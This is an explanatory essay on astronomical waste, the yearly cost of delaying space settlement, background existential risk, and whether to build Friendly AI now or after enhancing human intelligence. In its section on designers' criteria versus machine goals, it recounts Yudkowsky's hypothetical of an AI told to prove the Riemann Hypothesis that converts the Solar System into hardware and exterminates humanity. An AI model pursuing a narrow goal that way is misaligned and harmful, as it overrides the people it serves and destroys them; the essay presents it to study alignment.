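# Astronomical waste and the design of a long-run AI, and whether to build Friendly AI before or after enhancing human intelligence

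## What are the two questions, and why do they belong together?

Astronomical waste is the value lost by delaying the use of cosmic resources that could support good lives. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Astronomical Waste* (2003) named the idea and gave it its standard form. Bostrom observed that suns are now heating empty space with energy that a civilization with very advanced technology could use to sustain an enormous number of happy people. Even his most cautious estimate is that more than ten trillion possible lives are lost for every second of delay.

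Two practical questions about artificial intelligence depend on how seriously one takes a loss like that. First, if people could build a machine able to manage the universe's resources over the very long run, what should it do with them, and how fast? Second, should people build such a machine with their present abilities, or should they first raise human intelligence and let smarter people build it?

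### The basic terms

A superintelligence is a mind that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every intellectual task. A chess program does not qualify because it excels at only one. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, imagines a superintelligence guiding doctors to cure Alzheimer's disease by regrowing the patient's lost neurons. The usual reason for expecting such minds goes back to 1965, when the statistician I. J. Good suggested that a sufficiently able machine could improve its own intelligence, that each improvement would help it find the next, and that it would soon become far more intelligent than any human. Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues start from that proposal in *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*.

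A Friendly AI is a superintelligence whose goals are good for humanity and stay that way as it improves itself. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), wrote a near-book-length treatment of the subject, *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001). He defined friendliness by outward behaviour and left open what inside the machine would produce it. For example, a perfectly Friendly traffic controller would send cars down whichever side of the road actually led to fewer accidents, even if the humans around it had made the choice between left and right a political dispute. He also ruled out any safeguard that works only while the machine is unintelligent or misinformed, since it would fail as the machine improved. Most writers now say "aligned superintelligence" for much the same thing, and call the difficulty of building one the alignment problem.

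An existential risk is one that would end Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential. An asteroid large enough to kill everyone is an example. The 1918 influenza killed tens of millions of people but doesn't qualify, because humanity recovered. A world tyranny that nobody could ever overthrow, and that forbade people to leave the planet, would qualify even if no one died, because it would permanently curtail humanity's potential. It would also be a case of lock-in, a state in which nobody can any longer change the values or institutions that control the future.

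Human intelligence enhancement covers several different technologies. A genetic method would let parents who use in-vitro fertilization choose the embryo whose DNA predicts the highest intelligence. A drug would improve an adult's memory or concentration, and a brain implant might do the same. Whole brain emulation would copy the relevant structure of a particular person's brain and run that person's mind as software. A mathematician could then go on working as a program, perhaps faster than before or in many copies. A drug would help today's researchers, whereas embryo selection would take two decades or more to produce new ones, because the children would have to grow up first.

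The improvement that matters here is large. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, picture people one or two steps beyond Albert Einstein or the mathematician John von Neumann. They describe this in *Why would making humans smarter help?*, a page in the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

Finally, two views differ on whose well-being counts. On the total view, an outcome is better the more well-being it contains, including that of people who exist only because of our choices. On the person-affecting view, choices matter only for how they affect people who exist now or will exist whatever we choose. If a couple is deciding whether to have a child who would be happy, the child's happiness is a reason to go ahead on the total view but not on the person-affecting view, because if they decide against it, no child exists who has lost anything.

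The same disagreement looks very different when the subject is extinction. Bostrom estimated in 2003 that sudden extinction would shorten the lives of the six billion people then alive by an average of about 40 years. On the person-affecting view, that is roughly the whole loss, unless those people could have lived long enough to share in the settlement of space, but on the total view it is a tiny part, because everyone who would have lived later is lost too. Bostrom noted that one can reach the latter conclusion without being a utilitarian, as long as one doesn't count a person's welfare for less because many others are happy or because that person lives later.

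### What the decades cost, and what they might buy

The direct route means building Friendly AI with people of present ability. The enhancement-first route means holding back advanced AI, raising human intelligence substantially, and then having the enhanced people build Friendly AI. This route is deliberately slow. Yudkowsky and Soares say in the supplement that their version cannot run alongside an AI race. Governments would first have to shut down frontier AI development, and a large number of enhanced researchers would then need "years or decades" to solve the alignment problem. Developing the enhancement would take additional time, and genetic methods would also require waiting for the enhanced children to grow up.

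Advocates of waiting usually still want superintelligence eventually. Yudkowsky and Soares, in *But what about the benefits of smarter-than-human AI?*, write that it would be a great tragedy if humanity never created smarter-than-human minds. Bostrom also reads them as favouring superintelligence after a very long delay. So the dispute is mostly about the order of events and the value of the years in between.

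The waste argument offers one way to measure what is lost in those years, which is to count the good lives that the idle resources could have supported. This measure is natural on the total view. On the person-affecting view, most of that loss disappears, but the deaths of existing people during the delay still matter. Bostrom's 2026 paper estimates that 170,000 people die each day from disease, ageing and other causes, and a superintelligence might save many of them. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that a superintelligence built in haste would kill the same people, so they lose nothing by the delay. On both views, waiting also carries background risk, the yearly chance of existential catastrophe from causes other than launching a superintelligence, which accumulates over the delay. For example, an engineered pandemic in the thirtieth year of a halt would end the project along with everything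 else.

These losses have to be weighed against the benefits of delay. Bostrom compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who must decide whether, and when, to have risky surgery. The operation may kill the patient at once, but putting it off leaves a small daily risk that adds up. One of the considerations he lists is whether a more skilful surgeon is likely to become available. Enhancing human intelligence first is, in effect, a proposal to train that surgeon while the patient waits. tsvibt (2025) defends this route in *HIA and X-risk part 1*, arguing that it is much easier to make an AI that wreaks havoc than one that benefits humanity, so extra brainpower should help careful builders more than reckless ones. If that is right, waiting raises the chance of a good outcome, and the question is how large an increase would justify a delay of a given length.

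The design question also depends on how much is lost by delaying space settlement, but here the delay comes after the AI is launched. A Friendly AI could start settling space at once, or it could keep humanity safe and leave time for what some writers call the long reflection, a proposed period in which humanity works out what is valuable before committing the universe's resources. If a year of delay loses little relative to the value at stake, both the builders before launch and the people living under the AI afterward can take their time. If it loses a great deal, neither group can. Someone who accepts a fifty-year wait for better builders but wants the finished AI to start expanding immediately needs to explain why the two delays differ. The wait might improve safety while the reflection achieves nothing, for example, but the loss from delay can't be the explanation because it applies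 to both.

### Two senses of "waste"

Bostrom's original paper distinguishes the opportunity cost of settling space late, which he called waste, from "the risk of failure to colonize at all". The entry *Astronomical waste* on the EA Forum, a discussion site for the effective altruism movement, points out that later authors who use the phrase to argue for concern with the far future typically mean the cost of failed or flawed expansion. The researcher Carl Shulman, for example, wrote of the astronomical waste if a sudden asteroid impact made humanity extinct, which would prevent expansion rather than delay it. The entry suggests "astronomical stakes" for the wider idea.

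Confusing loss from delay with loss from failure can reverse a conclusion. Suppose, ignoring background risk, that people can either launch a superintelligence next year with a 50 percent chance that it turns out Friendly, or wait fifty years and have a 60 percent chance. Launching early reduces loss from delay, since it leaves the stars idle for forty-nine fewer years, but waiting cuts the chance of losing everything from 50 to 40 percent. Someone told to minimize astronomical waste could therefore choose either plan, depending on which loss they had in mind.

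The clash is even starker in the case of flawed expansion. Suppose an AI spread across the reachable galaxies as fast as physics allows and filled them with machinery of no value to anyone. Hardly any resources would sit idle, so there would be almost no loss from delay, but nearly all the potential value would be lost through failure.

The two losses also differ greatly in size. On the EA Forum entry's rough figures, a decade of delay loses about a millionth as much value as exposure to a 0.1 percent risk of existential catastrophe. A reader who hears "astronomical waste" and reacts to delay as strongly as to extinction will therefore hurry far too much. The safest way to keep the two senses of the phrase apart is to state the loss from delay as a rate, since extinction loses everything at once. The delay loss rate is the fraction of the future's attainable value that is lost for each year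 that space settlement starts later.

### A standard for designers and a goal for a machine

Bostrom argued in 2003 that utilitarians could replace "maximize expected utility" with a simpler maxim, "Minimize existential risk!" He was advising people on where to put their efforts. Neither the maxim nor the waste argument behind it is a specification for software.

A criterion is the standard by which designers compare possible AIs before they build one. A goal is what the AI works towards once it runs. The two are easy to confuse because the same words can express both. Yudkowsky discusses a stock example in which people ask an AI to solve the Riemann Hypothesis, a famous open problem in mathematics, and it converts the entire Solar System into computing hardware, exterminating humanity along the way. Whether a mathematical machine finds proofs is a good criterion for judging it, but finding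 the proof is lethal as the machine's only goal. Yudkowsky kept to this distinction in his own writing. He often summed up friendliness with a phrase that included "the elimination of involuntary pain, death, coercion, and stupidity", and he added that he meant the summary for fellow humans and not for a young AI.

To limit waste, designers might reasonably ask which design would lose the least of the future's value. That differs from giving an AI the sole goal of leaving no energy idle, which would give it reason to treat a century of human deliberation as a loss and inhabited planets as raw material. But an AI that had no goal about the stars, and only protected people from catastrophe while they made up their minds, could do very well by the designers' standard.

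A goal may still be able to match the criterion behind it. Yudkowsky points out that the Riemann story shocks the audience because they all recognize the behaviour as unfriendly. An AI that fully understood what the audience understands might need no compromise in its design, though that doesn't show anyone can build one.

### A short chronology

- 2001: Yudkowsky launched version 1.0 of *Creating Friendly AI* on 15 June.
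- 2003: Bostrom published the astronomical waste paper in the journal *Utilitas*.
- 2008: Oxford University Press published Yudkowsky's chapter *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk* (2008).
- 2011: Wei Dai, a computer engineer, argued for enhancement first in a post on the forum LessWrong.
- 2013: Luke Muehlhauser, then head of MIRI, took up the same question on 27 September in a post for the series *AI Risk and Opportunity*.
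- 2014: Bostrom published *Superintelligence*, which Mindplex's *Bostrom on AI development* (2026) credits with helping to make AI safety an academic field.
- 2025: Yudkowsky and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*; Astral Codex Ten gave the release date as 16 September.
- 2026: Bostrom released his timing paper, which Clark (2026), in *Import AI 445*, discussed on 16 February.

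Yudkowsky and Bostrom have both changed their positions over these years, though Bostrom's change is smaller or at least harder to interpret. By his own account in the book's supplement, Yudkowsky spent several years hoping to create AI as quickly as possible. By 2008 he was defending careful work on Friendly AI by people of present ability, and he now wants a halt, with enhancement as the most promising next step. Mindplex calls Bostrom's 2026 paper, *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, a striking evolution from the caution of his 2014 book, and its tone is different. But the paper adopts the person-affecting view as one of several perspectives, and Bostrom had already written in 2003 that people who hold this view should put more weight on speed. In the forum version, he notes that he had planned a matching analysis from the impersonal perspective, which counts possible future people,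 but had set it aside for later work "which might never get done".

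## How much is lost for each year of delay?

"Astronomical Waste", Bostrom's 2003 paper, gives three estimates of the potential lives lost by delay. The lowest is ten trillion per second, and the highest is larger by a factor of 10²³. This gap hardly matters when choosing between speed and safety, because that choice depends on what fraction of the future is lost with each year of delay, and the fraction is the same however many lives the future could hold.

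### Counting the lives

Bostrom starts from the stars. The Virgo Supercluster, the large collection of galaxies that includes the Milky Way, has roughly 10¹³ of them (ten trillion). He supposes that a very advanced civilization could use each star, together with a planet-sized computing structure, to perform 10⁴² operations per second. A typical estimate for the human brain is 10¹⁷ operations per second or fewer, and simulating enough of a person's surroundings to make the experience convincing adds little. The sum is then short:

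- 10¹³ stars × 10⁴² operations per second = 10⁵⁵ operations per second
- 10⁵⁵ ÷ 10¹⁷ operations per second for each mind = 10³⁸ minds running at once

If a life lasts about a century, a century's delay means losing 10³⁸ lives. A century contains about three billion seconds, so each second of delay loses about 3 × 10²⁸ lives, which Bostrom rounds to 10²⁹.

His second version doesn't involve computers. It assumes that about 10¹⁰ people, slightly more than now live on Earth, could live around an average star. The supercluster would then hold 10²³ people at a time. Dividing by the number of seconds in a century, as before, gives the familiar figure of over 10¹³ lives lost per second of delay.

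Most of these inputs are speculative. The 10⁴² figure comes from an unpublished manuscript by Robert Bradbury and assumes a molecular nanotechnology that nobody has built. The digital count also assumes that simulated minds have experiences. The biological version avoids both problems, but its figure of 10¹⁰ people per star is also an assumption. Every version assumes that interstellar settlement is possible and that the settlers' lives would be worth living. Bostrom thinks the second assumption is modest, since a civilization able to settle a supercluster could probably also provide minimally good conditions.

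Bostrom set aside the largest estimate, a loss of at least 10⁴⁶ lives per century, which the astronomer Milan Ćirković had derived from the rate at which entropy increases. He did so because it assumes that people could have put all the lost entropy to productive use, and no known technology comes close to doing that. He wanted a lower bound, and he wrote that the exact numbers mattered less than the fact that they were huge.

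### From lives to a fraction

Suppose *N* people could live on the available resources at any one time, and the resources last *T* years. Starting a year late loses *N* years of life out of a possible *N* × *T*, so the fraction lost is 1/*T*. This fraction is the same whether a star supports 10¹⁰ biological humans or 10²⁵ simulated minds.

Bostrom's comparison of risk and delay implies an upper limit on this fraction. He wrote that reducing existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of over 10 million years. If a percentage point of risk is worth a hundredth of the future's attainable value, then a delay of 10 million years loses at most a hundredth of that value, and the delay loss rate is at most one part in a billion per year. This fits his reason, which was that galaxies last for billions of years, while any delay people could realistically cause would last for years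 or decades.

At that rate, a century's delay loses one ten-millionth of the future. If digital lives are counted, that is 10³⁸ lives out of the 10⁴⁵ that the whole future would contain.

The 1/*T* formula assumes a fixed end date, so a year's delay shortens the future by a year. But if resources lasted until they were used, a civilization that started a year late could also finish a year late and lose nothing. The loss therefore depends on how fast the universe's unused resources run down.

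### Burning stars and receding galaxies

Stars burn whether or not anyone uses their light. Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković (2017), in *That is not dead which can eternal lie*, take the lifetime output of a star like the sun to be about 10 billion years of its present light. If starlight were the only usable energy, a year's delay would waste about one part in 10 billion of the star's lifetime output. Smaller stars burn more slowly, and the smallest red dwarfs last for trillions of years.

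Starlight may also be a poor measure of the energy a star could provide. The same paper calculates that a sun-like star turns only about 0.07 percent of its mass into radiation over its whole life. In *The Edges of Our Universe* (2021), the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord points out that matter falling into a black hole through the disc around it converts 5.7 percent of its mass into light, over eighty times as much. A civilization that could exploit this would lose little by having missed the starlight, but nobody knows whether the engineering is possible.

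The second process is the expansion of space, which is speeding up. As a result, light that leaves Earth today will never reach the most distant galaxies. Ord calculates that it can reach only those now within 16.5 billion light-years. He calls this region the affectable universe and estimates that it contains about 20 billion galaxies. Its radius, with the expansion factored out, shrinks by about one light-year each year. Since volume varies with the cube of the radius, the region loses three parts in 16.5 billion of its volume each year, or about one part in 5 billion.

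In absolute terms, this is about three galaxies a year. *The precipice* (Ord, 2020) argues that the relative loss is what matters, though the absolute loss might seem to call for a desperate rush. By Ord's figures, a delay of a million years puts 0.02 percent of the galaxies out of reach, 100 million years about 2 percent, and a billion years about 20 percent. After roughly 150 billion years, only the 55 gravitationally bound galaxies of the Local Group would remain within reach.

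| What runs down | Source of the figure | Loss per year | Delay that costs 1 percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Galaxies' useful lifespan | Implied by Bostrom | At most 1 part in 1 billion | At least 10 million years |
| Reachable galaxies | Ord | About 1 part in 5 billion | About 50 million years |
| Light of a sun-like star | Arithmetic from Sandberg and colleagues | About 1 part in 10 billion | About 100 million years |
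| Mass of a sun-like star | Arithmetic from Sandberg and colleagues | About 1 part in 15 trillion | Never, since starlight carries off only 0.07 percent |

The losses from receding galaxies and burning stars add up to roughly one part in 3 billion a year. Bostrom's figure was therefore conservative, overstating the loss by a factor of about three, and by more if people can extract energy from matter directly.

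No spacecraft can travel at the speed of light, but slower travel changes the number of galaxies within reach much more than the proportion lost with each year of delay. Armstrong and Sandberg (2013), in *Eternity in six hours*, calculate that probes could reach 116 million galaxies if launched at half the speed of light, 762 million at 80 percent and 4.13 billion at 99 percent. Even the last figure is well below Ord's 20 billion, partly because they count only bright galaxies and partly because their probes coast and gradually slow as space expands. Ord finds that the proportion lost to delay is nearly the same at any steady speed above about 2 percent of light speed.

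The speed of the ships matters far more than the launch date. Raising it from 50 to 80 percent of light speed multiplies the number of reachable galaxies by more than six, whereas a thousand years of delay puts about one in 5 million of them out of reach.

The launch need not take long either. In Armstrong and Sandberg's scenario, automated machines take Mercury apart in about 31 years and turn it into a swarm of solar collectors. These power the launch of tiny self-copying probes, each carrying a 30-gram payload, straight to every reachable galaxy. The design that uses the most energy needs six hours of the sun's output. If the payload had to weigh 500 tons, which they take as a reasonable upper bound, the worst case would need 11,400 years of the sun's output. At Ord's rate, a delay that long would lose about two parts in a million of the reachable galaxies. They ask what known physics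 allows and what future engineers could plausibly build, so the scenario is a reason to think settlement is possible, not a forecast. If intergalactic travel proved impossible, the attainable future would be far smaller, but receding galaxies would no longer add to the loss from delay.

Ord's rate also depends on the standard model of cosmology, in which the dark energy that accelerates the universe's expansion keeps a constant density. If that density changes only modestly, the results stay roughly the same. If the acceleration eventually stopped, there would be no fixed limit on how many galaxies a civilization could reach. The worrying case is that dark energy grows stronger, because expansion would then tear galaxies and even atoms apart within a finite time, and delay could cause greater losses. Ord notes that measurements were consistent with the standard model but could not yet exclude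 the alternatives.

### Would it pay to wait for a colder universe?

Sandberg and colleagues dispute that unused resources are going to waste. They argue that a civilization that wants to do as much computing as possible should gather its resources and then wait over a trillion years before using most of them. They call this aestivation, the word for an animal's sleep through a hot summer.

The argument rests on Landauer's principle, which says that erasing one bit of information takes at least *kT* ln 2 of energy, where *k* is Boltzmann's constant and *T* is the temperature of the surroundings. Some computing can avoid erasure, but every physical computer makes errors, and correcting them eventually requires erasing bits. Deep space is now about 2.7 degrees above absolute zero. It will cool as the universe expands, reaching a minimum of about 10⁻³⁰ degrees after about 1.4 trillion years.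 The same energy could then erase about 10³⁰ times as many bits. At that temperature, the energy in the Earth's mass alone could power more computation than people could get today from all the energy in the observable universe.

The practical gain would be much smaller. Below about 10⁻⁸ kelvin, which the universe should reach in some 270 billion years, quantum effects replace heat as the main source of errors. Sandberg and colleagues suggest that this might be a sensible time to start, when the gain would be a factor of a few hundred million. A civilization would still need to settle space before waiting, because the expansion of space carries matter out of reach. So if the hypothesis is right, most of the loss from burning stars disappears, but the loss from receding galaxies remains.

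In *Comment on 'The aestivation hypothesis for resolving Fermi's paradox'* (2019), the physicists Charles Bennett and Jess Riedel and the economist Robin Hanson replied that the argument measures the wrong quantity. They argue that a computer uses up negentropy when it erases a bit. Negentropy is roughly the amount by which a physical system falls short of complete disorder, and one bit of it erases one bit of error at any temperature. The large gain from waiting appears only if a computer has to dump its disorder into the background radiation of space.

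An ideal heat engine connecting two bodies at different temperatures can power the erasure of bits, pushing the resulting disorder into the cooler body until the temperatures are equal. The number of bits it can erase depends only on how far the two bodies were from equilibrium at the start, not on the temperature of deep space. The universe is full of such pairs. Until a civilization controls all the matter it can reach and has exhausted every such temperature difference, Bennett and colleagues conclude, it gains nothing by waiting. They agree that waiting for the universe to cool can help after that point, though even this might not hold in a more realistic model of the cosmos.

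The reply is more convincing, since Sandberg and colleagues' result needs an energy store that can do enormous work yet absorb almost no disorder, and most matter is not like that. Sandberg also confirmed to the critics that they had summarized his argument fairly. Accepting the reply means counting starlight that streams into empty space as a loss again. But the dispute can't raise the delay loss rate above the earlier estimates, because the cold-universe hypothesis only lowered the estimated loss from delay.

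### If others get there first

Competition from other civilizations could increase the loss from delay. In a footnote to the 2003 paper, Bostrom explained that he counted only the Virgo Supercluster because it was big enough to make his point. He added that the larger the region, the less certain it is that no other civilization will have settled part of it first.

*If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare* (Hanson, Martin and colleagues, 2021) quantifies that possibility with a model of "grabby" civilizations, which expand at a common speed, visibly change the regions they hold and stop only when they meet one another. If life has to pass through several very unlikely steps to reach the human level, most advanced life should appear long after today, so humanity looks strangely early. In the model, humanity is early because expanding civilizations will soon fill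 the universe, and a species like ours can arise only in a region they haven't yet taken.

The model has three parameters. Earth's history suggests the number of hard steps, for which the middle estimate is six. Treating humanity's date as a typical birth date for an expanding, or "grabby", civilization gives an estimate of how often such civilizations arise. We see none of them in the sky, which suggests that they expand at a large fraction of the speed of light, since slow ones would be visible long before they arrived. On these assumptions, grabby civilizations already hold 40 to 50 percent of the universe. Each will eventually control between 100,000 and 30 million galaxies, and humanity could meet one in 200 million to 2 billion years.

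That would cut humanity's share to between 1/700 and 1/200,000 of Ord's 20 billion galaxies. It would also raise the fraction lost each year. Suppose, for simplicity, that neighbours are equally far away on every side and approaching at the speed humanity would expand, and that the two frontiers would meet in *M* years if humanity left now. A year's delay brings the neighbours a year's travel closer. Because the two sides split the remaining gap, humanity's final radius shrinks by half a year's travel, and its volume by a fraction of about 1.5/*M*. If *M* is 2 billion years, the loss is a little under one part in a billion a year. If *M* is 200 million years, the loss is about seven parts in a billion a year, well above the ceiling that Bostrom's equation implies, and a delay of only 1.3 million years would lose one percent of the attainable future.

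How seriously to take these figures depends partly on what the absence of alien visitors implies. Armstrong and Sandberg calculate that probes launched at half the speed of light 2 billion years ago could have reached the Milky Way from any of about 2.6 million galaxies. If none did, expanding civilizations would seem to be rare, and humanity might face little competition. Hanson and colleagues answer that people could only find themselves in a region that nobody had taken, so the lack of visitors is weaker evidence of rarity than it appears.

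*Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) argues that machines might spread without leaving any large visible signature. If so, the absence of visible frontiers is weaker evidence that nobody is expanding, and the high speed that Hanson and colleagues infer from it is less certain. They also allow for subtler changes and slower expansion.

Bostrom's original count is fairly safe even in the crowded version. At the galaxy density Ord uses, 100,000 galaxies would fill a sphere roughly 300 million light-years in radius, while Sandberg and colleagues take a typical supercluster to be about 160 million light-years. Competition threatens the larger totals, for the whole affectable universe, more. But a neighbour would use the galaxies humanity lost, so on the total view the loss matters only to the extent that the neighbour would do less good with them.

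## Does the waste argument favour speed or safety?

Bostrom rejects the conclusion that we should hurry, though people who learn how many possible lives each second of delay loses will probably be drawn to it. Before rejecting it, he remarks that few other philanthropic causes could match the payoff from bringing settlement forward by even one second. On that view, faster research, or even faster economic growth, would be among the best things a utilitarian could work for.

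The waste argument favours caution over haste once it includes the chance that settlement never happens, because its huge totals also measure what a failure would destroy. For this reason, Bostrom thought a one-percentage-point cut in existential risk was worth a delay of over 10 million years, and he concluded that standard utilitarians should make reducing the risk priority "number one, two, three and four".

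Ten years later, Bostrom's *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* turned the conclusion into a rule of thumb called maxipok: maximize the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome that avoids existential catastrophe. Bostrom didn't claim the rule has no exceptions. Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* argues that many other interventions rival reducing existential risk in expected value, which matters if futures that avoid catastrophe can still be badly flawed.

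### The break-even rule

Suppose an AI launched today has a chance *p* of turning out Friendly, and one launched after *T* years has a chance *q*. Let *w* be the delay loss rate and *V* the value of a successful launch today. Ignoring background risk for the moment, launching now is worth *pV*, and waiting is worth *qV*(1 − *wT*). For any realistic delay, waiting is better when

(*q* − *p*) ÷ *p* > *wT*

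So regardless of the size of *V*, a delay is worthwhile if the proportional gain in the chance of success exceeds the length of the delay times the delay loss rate.

Bostrom's figures imply a loss of at most one part in a billion a year, so a 30-year delay loses at most three parts in 100 million. If the chance of success today is 50 percent, raising it to 50.0000015 percent would be enough to offset the delay. Even if rival civilizations are close enough to push the loss to seven parts in a billion a year, increasing the chance of success by about two parts in 10 million would make up for the 30 years.

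Raising the chance of success by one percentage point justifies a longer delay when that chance is low, because the proportional gain is larger. Bostrom's figure of about 10 million years is the low end, which applies if success is already nearly certain. The justified delay rises to 20 million years at even odds and 100 million if the chance is one in ten.

### The risk of waiting

Humanity would have to survive those 10 million years to collect the benefit. Let *h* be the background risk per year. The chance of surviving a wait of *T* years is then about 1 − *hT* when *hT* is small, and the rule becomes

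(*q* − *p*) ÷ *p* > (*h* + *w*)*T*

(For long waits the exact condition is that the natural logarithm of *q*/*p* exceeds (*h* + *w*)*T*.)

Suppose, for illustration, that the background risk is 0.1 percent a year. This is a million times the yearly loss from leaving stars unused, so on the total view almost all the expected loss from waiting comes from background risk. Waiting thirty years is then worthwhile only if it raises the chance of success by about 3 percent in relative terms, for example from 50 to 51.5 percent. A gain of one percentage point justifies a delay of about ten years if success is already nearly certain, or about twenty years if the odds are even.

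Background risk doesn't necessarily rule out waiting. A 60 percent chance of success after about fifty years is better than a 50 percent chance next year, as long as background risk stays below roughly 0.36 percent a year. But even for perfect safety, there is a limit to how long builders should wait, and it depends heavily on how likely they think they are to succeed today. If background risk is 0.1 percent a year, builders with a 90 percent chance of success should wait no more than about 105 years to make success certain, while builders with a 50 percent chance could wait nearly 700.

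### How large is the background risk?

The natural risk of human extinction is small. Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019), in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, estimated a limit on it from the survival of *Homo sapiens* for at least 200,000 years. If the yearly risk had been 1 in 14,000, the chance of surviving that long would have been about one in a million. They conclude that the yearly natural risk is almost certainly below 1 in 14,000 and probably below 1 in 87,000. Counting the two million years since the genus *Homo* appeared lowers the likely limit to 1 in 870,000.

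This method may be biased, because only a species that survives long enough to produce scientists can study its own record. The record might therefore look reassuring however dangerous the past was. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues tested several models of this bias. In the simplest, it raises the limits by less than a factor of two, because at a very high extinction rate any survivors would have become scientists unusually early and would see a short record. The method fails if scientists can emerge only after a very long and nearly fixed time, which they consider implausible.

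Even these low extinction rates matter more than the waste from delay. At 1 in 870,000 a year, humanity would have about one chance in 100,000 of surviving a 10-million-year wait. Even if we counted only the five great mass extinctions of the past 500 million years, and supposed that each would have ended humanity, the yearly risk would be ten times the upper limit on the yearly rate of loss from delay.

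Human-made risks are probably much larger, but nobody can measure them in the same way. ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins (2025) review the published estimates in *Extinction of the human species*. They regard nuclear war as unlikely to cause extinction directly, though it would leave survivors less able to deal with the next threat. They report that Ord and others put the direct risk from climate change very low, while some researchers argue that the worst cases remain dangerously unexplored. They are more worried about engineered organisms. In 2024, a group of leading biologists called for a halt to work towards "mirror bacteria", which might evade the immune systems of people, animals and plants because their molecules would be mirror images of those in all existing life.

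Ord estimates the total existential risk over the coming century at about one in six, including one in ten from unaligned AI and one in 30 from engineered pandemics. Without AI, that leaves around 7 percent a century, or 0.07 percent a year. The illustrative 0.1 percent a year matches a figure associated with the economist Nicholas Stern. *Extinction risk and longtermism* reports that another economist, Yew-Kwang Ng, thinks Stern's figure is at least ten times too high.

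Forecasters disagree by far more than a factor of ten. A 2022 tournament brought together specialists and superforecasters, people with a record of accurate short-range predictions. *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* gives the median estimate of the probability of human extinction by 2100, including from AI, as 6 percent among the specialists and 1 percent among the superforecasters. For pathogens alone, Bridget Williams and the Forecasting Research Institute report 1.01 percent from seven biorisk experts and 0.012 percent from the superforecasters. The other estimates they collect range from 0.01 to 3.3 percent, though these cover slightly different outcomes and periods.

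The table spreads each risk estimate evenly over its period and shows how much a 30-year wait would have to achieve if that estimate covered all the background risk.

| Estimate | What it covers | Risk per year | Proportional gain that repays 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Snyder-Beattie and colleagues, likely limit | Natural causes | 1 in 870,000 | 0.003 percent |
| Superforecasters, from Williams | Pathogens | 1 in 650,000 | 0.005 percent |
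| Biorisk experts, from Williams | Pathogens | 1 in 7,700 | 0.4 percent |
| Ord, with AI taken out | All other causes | 1 in 1,450 | 2 percent |
| Stern | Extinction | 1 in 1,000 | 3 percent |

The larger figures have little data behind them. ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins point out that research on extinction deals with extremely rare events, unprecedented technologies, or dangers that make one another worse. Ord claimed only that his numbers were the right order of magnitude. In 2013 Bostrom called estimates of 10 to 20 percent a century typical, but he added that they rely heavily on subjective judgment and that the most reasonable estimate could be much higher or lower. The tournament's organizers recruited some of their biorisk experts through groups concerned with existential risk, so those seven are probably more worried than their profession as a whole. The superforecasters earned their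 reputation on questions that resolved quickly, and their accuracy may not carry over to forecasts about 2100. Most of the figures also count only extinction, not permanent collapse or tyranny, so they could understate background risk even where they are accurate about extinction.

For a short delay, someone torn between two estimates of annual extinction risk can average them. If Stern's figure and one a tenth as large seem equally credible, the combined estimate for a 30-year delay is about 0.055 percent a year. Over very long periods, the combined estimate moves towards the lower figure, because humanity would probably already be extinct if the higher one were right. Over 10,000 years, it is about 0.017 percent a year.

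### When should the waiting stop?

In a simple model, people can launch a superintelligence whenever they like. If it is aligned, humanity is permanently safe, and if it isn't, humanity dies out. Each year of waiting lowers the chance of surviving until the launch by a fraction *h*, the background hazard, and raises the chance that the launch succeeds by a fraction *g*. Waiting another year is worthwhile while *g* is larger than *h*, so the best time to launch is when *g* has fallen to *h*.

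Suppose the chance of failure starts at 50 percent and research removes a tenth of what remains each year. If the background risk is 0.1 percent a year, the best time to launch is a little under 40 years from now, when the chance of failure has fallen to about 1 percent. If the background risk is 1 percent a year, the best time is about 17 years from now, when the chance of failure is still 9 percent. If research removes only a hundredth of the remaining failure risk each year and the background risk is 0.1 percent, the best time is about 170 years from now, and the chance of failure is again 9 percent.

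Replacing *h* with *h* + *w* includes waste in this calculation and, in the 40-year case, brings the launch forward by about five minutes.

If the background risk never falls below some fixed level, the model also implies that people should eventually launch the machine, however dangerous it remains, because humanity would otherwise be certain to die out. But they may not need to hurry. If natural hazards were the only background risk, the launch could wait hundreds of thousands of years.

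In the model, a government that fears destruction in a war faces a higher hazard than humanity does. If it puts its own hazard at 1 percent a year, it would launch at a 9 percent chance of failure, while humanity as a whole would do better to wait until that chance fell to 1 percent. Publishing a technique that cut the risk of failure from 15 to 5 percent could therefore make a catastrophe more likely, by leading that government to launch years too soon.

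Comparing one year with the next is also a poor guide to the enhancement-first route. Embryo selection might do nothing for AI safety for twenty years and then help a great deal. Someone applying the model year by year would see no progress in those twenty years and launch before the benefit arrived. The break-even rule makes the fair comparison, between launching now and launching after the whole wait.

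### Could moving faster be safer?

A respectable argument for speed, independent of the energy wasted by unused stars, is that it can reduce existential risk. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, consider a world in which the yearly risk depends only on how advanced technology is. People must pass through every level on the way up, so moving faster means spending less time at the dangerous ones. If it would take fifty years to get from cheap engineered pathogens to reliable defences against them, doing it in twenty-five would halve the exposure.

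In this model, speeding up lowers the total risk unless risk never falls towards zero fast enough, in which case catastrophe is certain at any speed. Stopping is the worst option. Trammell and Aschenbrenner imagine a shock that returns the world to 1924. The yearly risk might be lower then, but people would have to live through the nuclear standoffs of the twentieth century again, and if this happened enough times, one of the standoffs would presumably end in disaster. They add that richer societies are willing to give up more consumption for safety, so risk might rise and then fall as economies grow.

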